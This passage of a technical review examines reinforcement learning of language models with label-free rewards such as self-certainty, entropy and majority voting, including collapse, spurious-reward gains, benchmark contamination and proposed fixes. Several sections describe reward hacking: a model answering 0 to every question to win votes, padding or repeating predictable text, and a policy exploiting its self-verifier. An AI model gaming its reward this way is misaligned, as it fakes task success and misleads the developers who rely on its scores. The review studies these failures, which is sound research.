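Self-certainty and majority voting declined slowly, and their labels stayed accurate for longer than those of the other rewards. He and colleagues suggest that self-certainty is less aggressive because it compares each prediction with a uniform distribution. Majority voting depends only on final answers, so it does not directly reward predictable wording.

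A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer made answers shorter and shorter. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 500-token answer gets about 38,000 times the reward of a 600-token one. With gaps that large, GRPO would give the shortest of eight rollouts an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, almost regardless of their quality.

Both entropy-based rewards led to repetition. One averaged the entropy of the model's predictions, and the other averaged the log-probability of the tokens it wrote. Repeating a phrase improves either average because the repeated tokens are so predictable.

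The reward can favor short or repetitive answers whether or not the scorer is updated. A frozen copy of the model would also give short answers a higher total probability and assign high probability to repeated phrases. These flaws are in the formulas, so updating the model's weights doesn't remove them.

### One answer to every problem

A majority-vote reward has no such bias towards short or repetitive text, but it depends entirely on the policy's current answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied it on synthetic and real reasoning tasks in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. Training at first improved the model's answers and the votes that served as labels for the next round. With prolonged training, the model learned to maximise agreement, and its performance collapsed suddenly and completely. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines with majority voting on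 MATH, in three Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) prints two rollouts in which a model gets full reward for a useless answer. Both come from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 updates of majority-vote training on science questions. In one, the model correctly works out that preparing a sugar solution of a given concentration takes 68.4 grams of sugar. In the other, it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. Each time, it then gives 0 as its final answer and earns the full reward because all the other rollouts for the same question also answered 0.

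Always answering 0 is a very easy way to win a vote, since the policy doesn't need to solve the problem or even read it. It's also hard to train the policy out of this, because the reward gives GRPO no gradient once all the rollouts agree.

Freezing the voter would block this exploit. If the starting model's votes supplied the labels, answering 0 would earn a reward only when the starting model had also settled on 0. In the self-grading experiment by Zhu and colleagues, an unreliable judge likewise did far more damage when it changed with the policy than when it stayed frozen.

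### Certainty without accuracy in code

Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 with four certainty rewards: self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability and the gap between the two most likely tokens. They compared this training with GRPO rewarded by test results.

On LiveCodeBench, the run with test results reached 15.4% at update 100. Token entropy had reached 16.6% by update 30, and average log-probability 15.1% by update 50, but neither improved further. Self-certainty fell to 9.3% by update 200. By update 100, the models trained on certainty were behaving very differently from the one trained on test results:

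| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | About 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | About 5,300 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6 to 36.2 | 24.5 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2 to 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

All four rewards were averages over tokens. In He and colleagues' experiments, rewards that averaged entropy or log-probability led to padding, but here the answers shrank to about a seventh of their original length or less. The starting model probably explains the difference. It wrote long chains of reasoning with many points of hesitation, so it could raise its average by cutting those points. A base model that writes short solutions has less to cut and may gain more by adding predictable text.

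Jin and colleagues also tested whether certainty still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. At update 105, after about one pass through the data, the model trained on self-certainty had higher certainty on both right and wrong answers. All four certainty measures separated right answers from wrong ones less well in this model than in the one trained on test results.

Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics. After training on self-certainty, Qwen2.5-3B separated its correct and incorrect MATH500 answers better than the model trained on true answers did, which they took as evidence against reward hacking. Both findings could be right, because a score can be informative early in training and stop being informative later. The two studies also used different tasks and starting models, so the number of updates may not fully explain the difference.

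Run length is consistent with the results on code. Zhao and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-3B's LiveCodeBench score from 9.3% to 15.3% in 50 updates of 64 programming problems each. Jin and colleagues used the same batch size, and the model they trained on self-certainty had not deteriorated by update 50. Another 40 updates with test results brought its score to 15.1%, about the same as training on test results from scratch. The same 40 updates starting from update 105 brought it to only 12.0%.

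Jin and colleagues conclude that training with test results can't repair a model after too much certainty training. Their appendix supports this less strongly than their main text. When training with test results began from update 105, the token-entropy model recovered to 14.8% and the model trained on the gap between the top two tokens recovered to 14.2%. Both scores were within half a point of what the same model reached when starting from update 50. The lasting damage was clearest in the model trained on self-certainty.

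They also trained on 279 LiveCodeBench problems. The answers took longer to shorten, but rewarding self-certainty still reduced accuracy on those problems from 16% to 10%. This qualifies He and colleagues' finding that training on small sets is safer, which they established using majority voting on 32 and 128 problems.

### Exploiting a gap or changing the measure

When the scorer is a frozen copy of the policy, the policy can exploit it by changing until it finds text that the copy overrates. Updating the scorer along with the policy keeps the two models the same. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, this stopped the policy from adding solved problems to its answers, at least for the length of the test.

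When the scorer is updated with the policy, the policy both produces the answers and scores them. Training can then raise the reward by changing how the policy scores answers, without improving the answers. This can happen without a separate judge for the policy to fool. Jin and colleagues' model became more confident in its wrong programs as well as its right ones. In the majority-vote example, the policy came to give 0 as its most common answer to unrelated questions.

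Developers could tell these exploits apart by having the starting model score answers from late in training. If it also gives them high scores, the policy has learned to produce text that even the original measure overrates. If the high scores disappear, the measure has changed during training. Without this check, a rising reward curve is hard to interpret. Average self-certainty scores of 24 early in training and 34 later come from different scorers, so the increase doesn't show that the starting model would have scored the later answers higher.

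Some would object to using the term "reward hacking" when the measure itself changes. The term implies that a designer chose a measure and the policy found a way around it. Here, the designer rewarded the policy for agreeing with itself, and a policy that always answers 0 does that perfectly. On this view, the objective was wrong from the start, and "sharpening" is a better name for what training does.

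*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), like He and colleagues' theorem, predicts that majority-vote training settles on the model's most likely answer. The paper calls this reward hacking if the answer is wrong. The term can be awkward because the same process counts as successful training if the answer is right, so the label describes the result rather than how the policy reached it.

But behavior can still count as hacking when the objective itself is bad. The boat that circled to collect power-ups also did exactly what its score rewarded. He et al. use the term in its looser sense when they call their majority-vote runs "obvious reward hacking", because the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

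The stricter definition by Laidlaw and colleagues is harder to apply. It requires quality to end below its starting level, and Qwen2.5-3B's fall from 52.4% to 45.4% in *No Free Lunch* meets that condition. But the proxy must also correlate with quality at the start, which assumes that the proxy stays fixed. A scorer that is updated during training may have lost that correlation by the end.

The term "reward hacking" fits best when the policy earns its reward with little regard to the problem, such as by always answering 0 or repeating a predictable phrase. It fits less well when the policy only becomes more confident in a wrong answer it already preferred, as the sharpening theorem describes. A more accurate starting model would have fewer wrong answers to reinforce, but always answering 0 would still win every vote, however accurate the model was at the start.

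## Where the early gains come from

Accuracy usually rose at first, even in the runs that ended in collapse. On some of the most widely used models, it also rises under the same conditions when the reward is unrelated to correctness. The early rise on those models is therefore not evidence that confidence and agreement track correctness, though supporters of intrinsic rewards take it as such.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

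Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the true answers with worse and worse substitutes. For the majority-vote reward, they sampled 64 answers to each problem before training and used the most common one as a fixed label. The format reward went to any response with something in the final-answer box. For the wrong-label reward, they kept only problems whose majority answer was wrong and rewarded responses that matched it. The random reward gave each response 1 or 0 by coin toss.

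The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

Labels that were always wrong did almost as well as those in the first two rows, so the results in those rows don't show that the model's votes were accurate.

The gains depended on the test. On AIME 2024, rewarding true answers added 15.3 points of accuracy, and the random, wrong-label and format rewards each added about 10. On AIME 2025, written after the model's training data ended, rewarding true answers clearly worked best, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

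The gains also depended on the model. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models. Format and wrong-label rewards helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models too, but nearly always left Llama and OLMo models flat or made them worse. Zuo and colleagues' method of majority voting on test questions also worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, had no effect on the rest. Zuo and colleagues had raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH-500 by 15 points with this method, so the training setup must matter as well as the model family.

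### How a random reward can have an effect

A random reward shouldn't move the model in any particular direction on average. Rewarded and penalised rollouts are equally likely to be correct, so GRPO's advantages cancel out.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clipping rule. The rule sets thresholds for each token's probability, often 20% above and below its value when the model generated the rollouts. Above the upper threshold, positive advantages have no effect, but negative ones still lower the probability. Below the lower threshold, negative advantages have no effect, but positive ones still raise it. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper threshold of 1.08, so clipping can only raise its probability. A token with a probability of 0.02 can cross either of its thresholds, 0.016 and 0.024, so the two effects partly cancel. Clipping therefore tends to make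 likely tokens likelier, whatever the rewards are.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced the same steady improvement over 650 steps, although individual runs still drifted up or down by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes clipped training on random rewards as mostly changing the policy's entropy.

Making a model do more of what it usually does is helpful only if its usual behaviour is good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves problems by writing Python code and then predicting the code's output, since it can't run anything. Shao and colleagues compared how often models did this before training, and how well it worked:

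| Model | Answers with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

(One table in the paper gives 35% for the top right figure, but only 28% fits the model's overall accuracy.)

Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of Python answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to around 90% or more. When answers containing Python received no reward, the format reward stopped helping this model. The fine-tuned OLMo model is bad at reasoning with Python, and the format and wrong-label rewards had lowered its performance. With Python answers unrewarded, they improved it by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively. Python isn't the whole explanation, because the wrong-label reward still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's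 MATH-500 score under the same restriction.

A developer can get much of the gain without training. Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same group's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task added 19.4 points, nearly as much as training on random rewards. The original 49.4% evidently understated what the model could do.

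### Test problems in the training data

The model may also have seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether they could complete it word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
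| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly from only the first 60% of the question, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Easily guessed endings can't explain a gap this large, or its disappearance on newer tests.

This affects much of the evidence for intrinsic rewards. Zuo and colleagues' best-known result, on AIME 2024, came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the self-certainty experiments used Qwen models and MATH500.

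Wu and colleagues then built a test from randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which no model could have seen in training. On this test, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that contamination is the main reason uninformative rewards seem to work.

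The evidence of contamination is strong, but the experiment doesn't quite support the conclusion. Random arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in ways other than being new, and a reward could fail there because of those differences. Leaked answers alone also can't explain why accuracy rises during training, because the model had them from the start. Something must make them easier for the model to produce.

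In Wu and colleagues' own results, Qwen base models score much worse with the official chat template, the fixed wrapper of markers and instructions around each message, than without it. The results suggest that much of the apparent gain from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only brings the model back to its score without the template.

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate on benchmark questions with changed numbers, which memorised answers can't explain. But the model stopped using code when a question was retold as a different story. Both findings would fit a model that had memorised methods.

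Replies to the contamination argument have been indirect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* points out that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That is weak reassurance, since Wu and colleagues' concern is that the web pages used for pretraining contained copies of test problems. The abstract of Shao and colleagues' February 2026 revision attributes the gains to clipping and the Python habit and doesn't mention contamination, but it says that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect "genuine capability improvements". *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) accepts memorisation as the cause and looks for the network layers responsible. It treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, although better formatting could produce the same change.

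Whether the model recalls answers or relies on a good habit, training brings out something it could already do. A confidence reward could do the same even if it doesn't reliably indicate which answers are right.

### Learning to answer in the required form

The most dramatic result for self-certainty comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model that at first met chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense. Zhao and colleagues trained it on the MATH problems:

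| Test | Before | Self-certainty | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.2% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| MATH500 | 9.0% | 53.0% | 56.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 0% | 9.9% | 5.6% |
| CRUXEval | 0% | 29.6% | 32.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 29.7% | 31.0% | 31.5% |

The model is unlikely to have learned grade-school arithmetic from 58 updates. Its jump from almost zero to 71% looks mostly like the result of learning to respond to the chat format. MMLU-Pro (last row), a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, is the only one of these tests that Zhao and colleagues ran with the benchmark's own prompt instead of the chat format, and there the model did reasonably well from the start and barely improved. However, training on mathematics might not have helped much with MMLU-Pro's other subjects anyway.

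Larger base models show signs of the same problem. Qwen3-14B started at 79.4% on MATH500 but only 48.0% on GSM8K, which is much easier, and self-certainty raised the GSM8K score to 86.4%. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained far less on GSM8K. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct went from 68.8% to 72.3%, and a fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B from 69.1% to 71.0%.

Formatting may explain the entire early rise in one of the *No Free Lunch* runs. If correct answers count even when badly formatted, Qwen2.5-3B solved no more problems after 20 updates than before them.

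It also helps explain why coding improved after training on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues show Qwen2.5-3B's attempts at a problem about loading boxes onto trucks. At the start, and after 10 and 20 updates, the model returned only the prompt's placeholder comment marking where the code should go. After 30 updates it wrote a real but incorrect program, and after 40 a correct one. Their example from the model trained on true answers, which is for a different problem, still has only the placeholder.

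Zhao and colleagues have evidence that self-certainty does more than this. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on random rewards, its performance fell sharply, so GRPO updates don't automatically help in their setup. But self-certainty might favour readable answers over gibberish, which a random reward doesn't, so a format-only reward would be a better control. Prabhudesai and colleagues tried one on a model that already followed instructions, and it produced about a third as much gain as their entropy reward.

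Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better after training on self-certainty than after training on true answers. This suggests self-certainty was still informative at the end of a short run. But it doesn't show that this information caused the gain, because a model that has stopped producing nonsense could also have more meaningful confidence scores.

The OLMo result is harder to dismiss. On MATH, self-certainty helped the fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B almost exactly as much as true answers did. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, format and wrong-label rewards made the same model worse. Zhao and colleagues also respond to concerns about contamination by noting that the model's training data is open, but that only makes it possible to check for contamination.

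The comparison between the two papers is rough because the same model started at 21.4% in Shao and colleagues' setup and at 30.2% in Zhao and colleagues', a larger difference than the seven-point gain from self-certainty. Training may also have led the model to drop a bad habit, such as writing Python. Even so, if a reward steers a model towards a better method and wrong labels don't, that reward must carry some information about correctness.

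### Improvement that spreads between problems

Single-problem training runs by He and colleagues suggest that the early gains come from changes shared across problems. Training on a single problem rarely corrected the model's answer to it, so reinforcing existing answers one by one can't account for a rise of ten or twenty points. Yet training on problems where the reward favoured wrong answers still corrected the model's answers to two unseen problems. Shao and colleagues' wrong-label reward had a similar effect on a larger scale.

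He and colleagues attribute the improvement on unseen problems to sharpening, which they say helps wherever the model's confidence matches correctness. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to finish its solution and put the answer in the box, which helps on every problem, regardless of which answer it practised. Reading the model's solutions to the two unseen problems from before training would help decide between these explanations. The improvement was in formatting if those solutions had the right result in the wrong form, but not if they had a mistake in the mathematics.

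### How the starting model affects the outcome

If training mainly brings out existing abilities, the starting model should matter a lot. He et al. tested this by training 11 Qwen and Llama models on the same 17,000 problems with majority voting.

In the Qwen family, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a distillation of DeepSeek-R1 stayed stable, with an average vote reward between 0.3 and 0.6. The ordinary base and instruction-tuned versions reached full agreement by about step 180. All the Llama models eventually collapsed, first the base version, then the versions with extra mathematics training or supervised fine-tuning, and finally the instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning therefore delayed collapse in the Llama family but did not noticeably help in the Qwen family.

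Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable for much longer than the larger Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematics training stayed stable about 40 steps longer than its 8-billion-parameter version. He et al. suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the reward.

They also propose using the number of training steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training with true answers. They measure reward accuracy, the share of rollouts for which the vote gives the same reward as the true answer would. The collapse step is when reward accuracy falls below 1%, which happens only when nearly all rollouts agree on wrong answers.

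Among seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME 2024 from one pass of training with true answers. The collapse step predicted this gain better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts and its chance in one. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Measuring all seven collapse steps took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

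This could be a useful way to choose a model, but seven is a small sample. The collapse steps also fall into two groups, one below 25 and the other above 110, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between those groups. And Qwen models can reproduce part of the AIME 2024 test from memory, which may inflate their gains.

He et al. say that the method needs no true answers, but calculating reward accuracy requires them. A developer without them could instead watch for the vote reward approaching 1, but that also happens when a model settles on correct answers, as happened in their run on 32 problems.

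### What a fair test would need

To find out whether confidence tracks correctness, researchers would first need each model's best score before training, not its score with an awkward prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim of better reasoning, the trained model should at least outscore the original model when the original is given a few worked examples.

Researchers could compare self-certainty, the intrinsic reward, with a format-only reward under identical settings. If self-certainty did no better, its gain would show only that the model had learned to present its answers properly. A wrong-label reward would be another useful control, because it also favours clear, complete answers but rewards wrong results.

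The test problems should be newer than the model's training data. Random arithmetic problems can be generated in any quantity, but they cover little of mathematics, so new competition problems are needed as well. Scores are also less precise when a test has few problems. One question on AIME is worth 3.3 percentage points, and even on a test of 500 problems, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points.

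The experiment should include at least one model family besides Qwen, and training should continue for several passes through the data, without using labelled problems to decide when to stop. Each of the main studies has only some of these features. Zhao et al. used several model families, but their runs were short and had no format-only control. Prabhudesai et al. included that control, but trained mostly on the test questions. He et al. trained for longer and compared many models, but two of their three tests were AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

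## Whether collapse can be prevented without human labels

He et al. call collapse a fundamental limit of intrinsic rewards. Even with their most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates. Other researchers treat collapse as an engineering problem and have proposed fixes.

Engineering choices affect when collapse happens. In He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, splitting each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates made the policy collapse within 20 steps, which they attribute to applying rewards from before the policy had changed. A single update on the whole batch was the most stable choice, but it only delayed the collapse. A remedy that looks successful after a short run may also only be delaying collapse.

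### An example where accuracy has to fall

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, construct a tiny policy that can answer one question in three ways. Before training, 80% of its answers are wrong and have a self-certainty of 0, 19% are right and have a self-certainty of 1, and 1% are wrong and have a self-certainty of 2. (These scores leave out a part that all the answers share.) Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(θ × self-certainty) and renormalises, with θ growing over time:

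| θ | Unsure and wrong | Fairly sure and right | Very sure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 2.2 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 6 | Under 1% | 4% | 95% |

Accuracy peaks at 52% and then falls towards zero, while average self-certainty keeps rising.

The peak in accuracy can't be detected from the policy alone. If the very confident answers had been the right ones, the scores and updates would have been identical, but accuracy would have risen towards 100%. Any reward computed only from the policy would be the same in both cases. This supports He and colleagues' view, but it shows only that no such reward can guarantee that collapse is prevented. A real model's most confident answers may often be right, and a remedy could work well on such a model.

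### Stopping early

The obvious remedy is to stop training near the peak in accuracy. A KL penalty can have the same effect. In the example, the exact solution of the training objective with β = 0.46 would hold accuracy at 52%. But the developer needs to know where the peak is to choose either the stopping point or β.

Collapse is hard to detect from the reward alone. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on self-certainty, its accuracy on MATH fell from 73.4% at update 30 to zero at update 80, while average self-certainty rose only from 55.0 to 61.5. Entropy changed proportionally much more, falling from 0.096 to 0.028, so it might serve as a warning. But in a separate comparison, filtering out low-entropy answers during training left final accuracy at 61.4%, slightly below the 62.7% reached without the filter.

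He and colleagues suggest using short trial runs to decide when to stop, but their marker for collapse requires true answers. Measuring accuracy on a small labelled set would be simpler. With 200 problems, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a fall like the one above. Early stopping then works, but it requires a few labels and gives up any improvement that might have come later.

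### Training on a small test set

He et al. recommend intrinsic rewards for test-time training, in which a model trains on the same questions it has to answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, using all 40 in every batch. The vote reward and true accuracy both rose, then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved too. With the same batch size, training on about 17,000 problems produced the usual rise and fall.

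A training run on 32 problems whose majority answers were wrong also improved accuracy on AIME and AMC, but it left the model certain of its wrong answers to those 32 problems. The benchmark gains therefore don't show that test-time training would help a developer who wanted answers to the training problems themselves.

The stability of these runs is less impressive than the number of updates suggests. In the ordinary 32-problem run, the model soon gave consistent answers to nearly every problem, so it went 600 updates without collapsing partly because the reward had almost stopped training it.

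A self-certainty reward doesn't stop updating the model in this way, because two answers nearly always differ slightly in confidence and GRPO magnifies small differences. That may be why Jin and colleagues found that self-certainty lowered accuracy on a set of only 279 programming problems.

### Rephrased questions and a slower copy

*Co-rewarding* makes it harder for the policy's answers to agree by accident. One version uses agreement across different wordings of a question, and the other takes its labels from a copy of the model that is slowly updated to match the policy.

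In the first version described by He and colleagues, an answer earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to a rephrased one. Suppose most rollouts give the wrong answer, 12, to the original question and the right answer, 15, to the rephrased one. Both answers then earn one point, so 12 loses its advantage. If the error comes from the model's mathematics rather than the wording, 12 may win both votes and earn two points. A policy that answers 0 to every question also earns two points each time.

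A slow copy would delay that exploit, because the policy couldn't change the labels immediately. But if the copy moves 1% of the way towards the policy at each update, it absorbs 63% of a lasting change within 100 updates. Neither version adds outside information about which answer is right, so there is no reason to expect the design to give permanent protection.

### Comparing confidence across the whole answer

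Lu and colleagues' own remedy, Selective Internal Feedback, keeps self-certainty but replaces the average over all tokens, which Intuitor uses, with a stricter comparison:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a problem. Answers shorter than 550 tokens take no part in the comparison or the update.
2. For each remaining answer, the method sorts the tokens from most to least certain. It then averages their self-certainty within ten windows of 100 tokens, spread evenly over the ranking.
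3. One answer beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 if not. If all the rewards for a problem are equal, the method skips that problem.

Suppose a padded answer averages 50 in its two most certain windows and 10 in the other eight, while a plain answer averages 15 in all ten. The padded answer has the higher overall average, 18 against 15, so Intuitor would reward it more. Under the new rule, the plain answer wins because it scores higher in eight of the ten windows.

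Lu and colleagues trained three models on MATH. The table gives their average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The Intuitor, majority-vote and true-answer rows show results from the checkpoint that scored best on labelled validation problems, so these methods benefited from early stopping.

| Reward | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.7% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
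| Intuitor | 24.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| Majority vote | 27.1% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Selective Internal Feedback, final checkpoint | 26.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| True answers | 27.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

The new method beat Intuitor on all three models without needing labels to choose a checkpoint, but it did worse than majority voting on Llama. On the two Qwen models, it also beat training with true answers. That result calls for caution because the method's reward contains less information about correctness than the true answers do. Some of the method's advantage probably comes from other effects, such as changes in how the model writes its solutions.

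The best evidence that the stricter comparison matters is a control experiment. The comparison rewards at most two of eight eligible answers, so Lu and colleagues tried rewarding the two with the highest average self-certainty instead. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 75.9% on MATH at update 20 but ended at 6.1%. Randomly discarding 40% of the answers under Intuitor's reward left the model at 15.1%, and discarding 10% left it at zero. Neither an all-or-nothing reward nor training on fewer answers was enough to prevent collapse.

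The method seems to have slowed the decline but not stopped it. Between the middle and the end of training, its accuracy on the training batches fell from 75.2% to 71.1%, while Intuitor's fell from 68.6% to 24.6%. The run lasted only 115 updates, or one pass through MATH.

Another of their experiments shows that short runs can be misleading. They removed the window comparison in test-time training on five benchmarks. With eight answers per problem, this left the same rule as in the control, which rewards the two most confident answers. After 40 updates, this version averaged 46.8%, within half a point of the full method, even though training with the same rule had collapsed in the longer MATH run.

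A policy might also learn to satisfy the stricter comparison. Text that is predictable throughout would win in every window, and the 550-token minimum doesn't exclude long, repetitive text. Lu and colleagues note that their theory doesn't guarantee that the method is stable.

### Buying a few true answers

If wrong majority votes cause collapse, removing them should prevent it. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested this on three Qwen3 models in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026). With ordinary majority-vote training, accuracy rose and then quickly collapsed. When they left out every problem with a wrong majority answer, training stayed stable.

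However, identifying the wrong votes requires knowing the true answers. The remaining votes all match those answers, so the stable run was in effect supervised training on problems the model could already solve by majority vote. The run shows that wrong labels drive the collapse, but filtering them out this way isn't a label-free remedy.

Their practical method, CARE, obtains true answers for 20% of the problems in each batch. It chooses these problems by estimating how much the true label would change GRPO's advantages. Suppose four of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, two give the right one and the other two give different wrong answers. The vote gives the first four advantages of 1 and the rest −1. The true label gives the two correct rollouts 1.73 and the others −0.58. The distance between the two lists of advantages is 5.0. If none of the rollouts were right, the true label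 would make every advantage zero, and the distance would be only 2.8. A label is therefore most useful on a problem that the model sometimes solves but usually gets wrong.

CARE can't compute this distance before buying the label, so it trains two small classifiers on the labels it has already bought. The first predicts whether the majority answer is right, using the model's hidden states, the spread of its answers and their lengths. CARE keeps the most reliable majority answers as labels, weighting them by their predicted reliability. The second classifier estimates which of the remaining problems would benefit most from a true answer. CARE buys labels for those and drops the rest.

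Wang and colleagues trained for two passes through a dataset built from DAPO-17k. These are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, true answers for a chosen 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
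| True answers for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random fifth of the problems barely helped, because many of the votes on the rest were still wrong. Training on the labelled fifth alone worked better than adding the voted labels, so much of CARE's advantage probably comes from the data it discards. CARE kept training stable for two passes, longer than majority voting did in the same experiments, but the comparison doesn't extend to the four passes that He and colleagues reached.

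### Certainty alongside a verifier

*Know When to Explore* (Li, Yuan et al., 2025) combines a certainty reward with a check against the true answer. The method needs a reference answer for every problem, so it doesn't reduce the need for labels. It does show what a certainty reward adds when the true answer is also available.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with 16 rollouts per problem. If more than 40% of the rollouts failed, the method penalised certainty to encourage the model to try something different. If fewer failed, it rewarded certainty. (The printed formula for certainty has the wrong sign, but the training curves match this description.)

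The average over four mathematics benchmarks was 45.9% with the verifier alone and 46.9% with the combined reward. Always rewarding certainty gave 45.4%, while always penalising it gave 46.7%. These differences are small, but they suggest that always rewarding certainty doesn't improve on a reliable verifier.

Li and colleagues found in early experiments that the policy hacked the certainty signal even with the verifier in place. They then rescaled certainty within each group to between 0 and 1 and gave it a weight of 0.05, so that a confident wrong answer could never outscore a correct one. But when all 16 rollouts are correct, the verifier scores them equally and their rewards differ only in certainty. If GRPO normalises the combined reward, it turns those differences of at most 0.05 into full-sized advantages, so the policy trains on confidence alone on easy problems.

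### Checks outside the model

A more promising way to avoid human labels is to have something other than the model check its answers. He et al. describe two examples. Absolute Zero trains a model on programming tasks and gets the correct results by running code. AlphaProof trains on millions of mathematical problems that software has translated into a formal language, and a proof checker verifies each proof.

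These checks supply information that the model may lack. If the model confidently predicts that a program prints 12 but it prints 15, the reward corrects the mistake, whereas a majority vote would have reinforced it.

But each check covers only part of what people want. Running a program shows what it does only on the inputs someone chose. If the model writes both the program and its tests, both may contain the same misinterpretation of the task. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may be a poor translation of the original problem. Outside mathematics and programming, there is often no comparable check.

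### What the Countdown experiment measured

He et al. tested self-verification, in which a model judges its own solutions. They used Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 23 from 2, 3 and 7 with 2 + 3 × 7. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000.

The training reward must have been the model's own True or False verdict, though the paper's wording leaves some doubt. The paper mentions a ground-truth scoring function when it describes how rewards were computed, but it also calls the model's verdict the "proxy reward used during training" and tracks how often this reward was accurate. If the scoring function had supplied the reward, the reward would have been accurate 100% of the time. The scoring function supplied the reward for a comparison run and measured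 the accuracy of all the runs.

Self-verification produced higher accuracy than a reward for average log-probability. The verdicts became less accurate around update 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy trying to exploit the verifier. Their accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising.

They interpret the recovery as resistance to reward hacking. But a verifier that approved everything would be right as often as the policy was, so its verdicts could become more accurate just because the policy solved more puzzles. Approving everything would give GRPO nothing to learn from, though, so some verdicts must still have distinguished right from wrong. The experiment shows that the policy recovered from one dip, not that it couldn't exploit the verifier.

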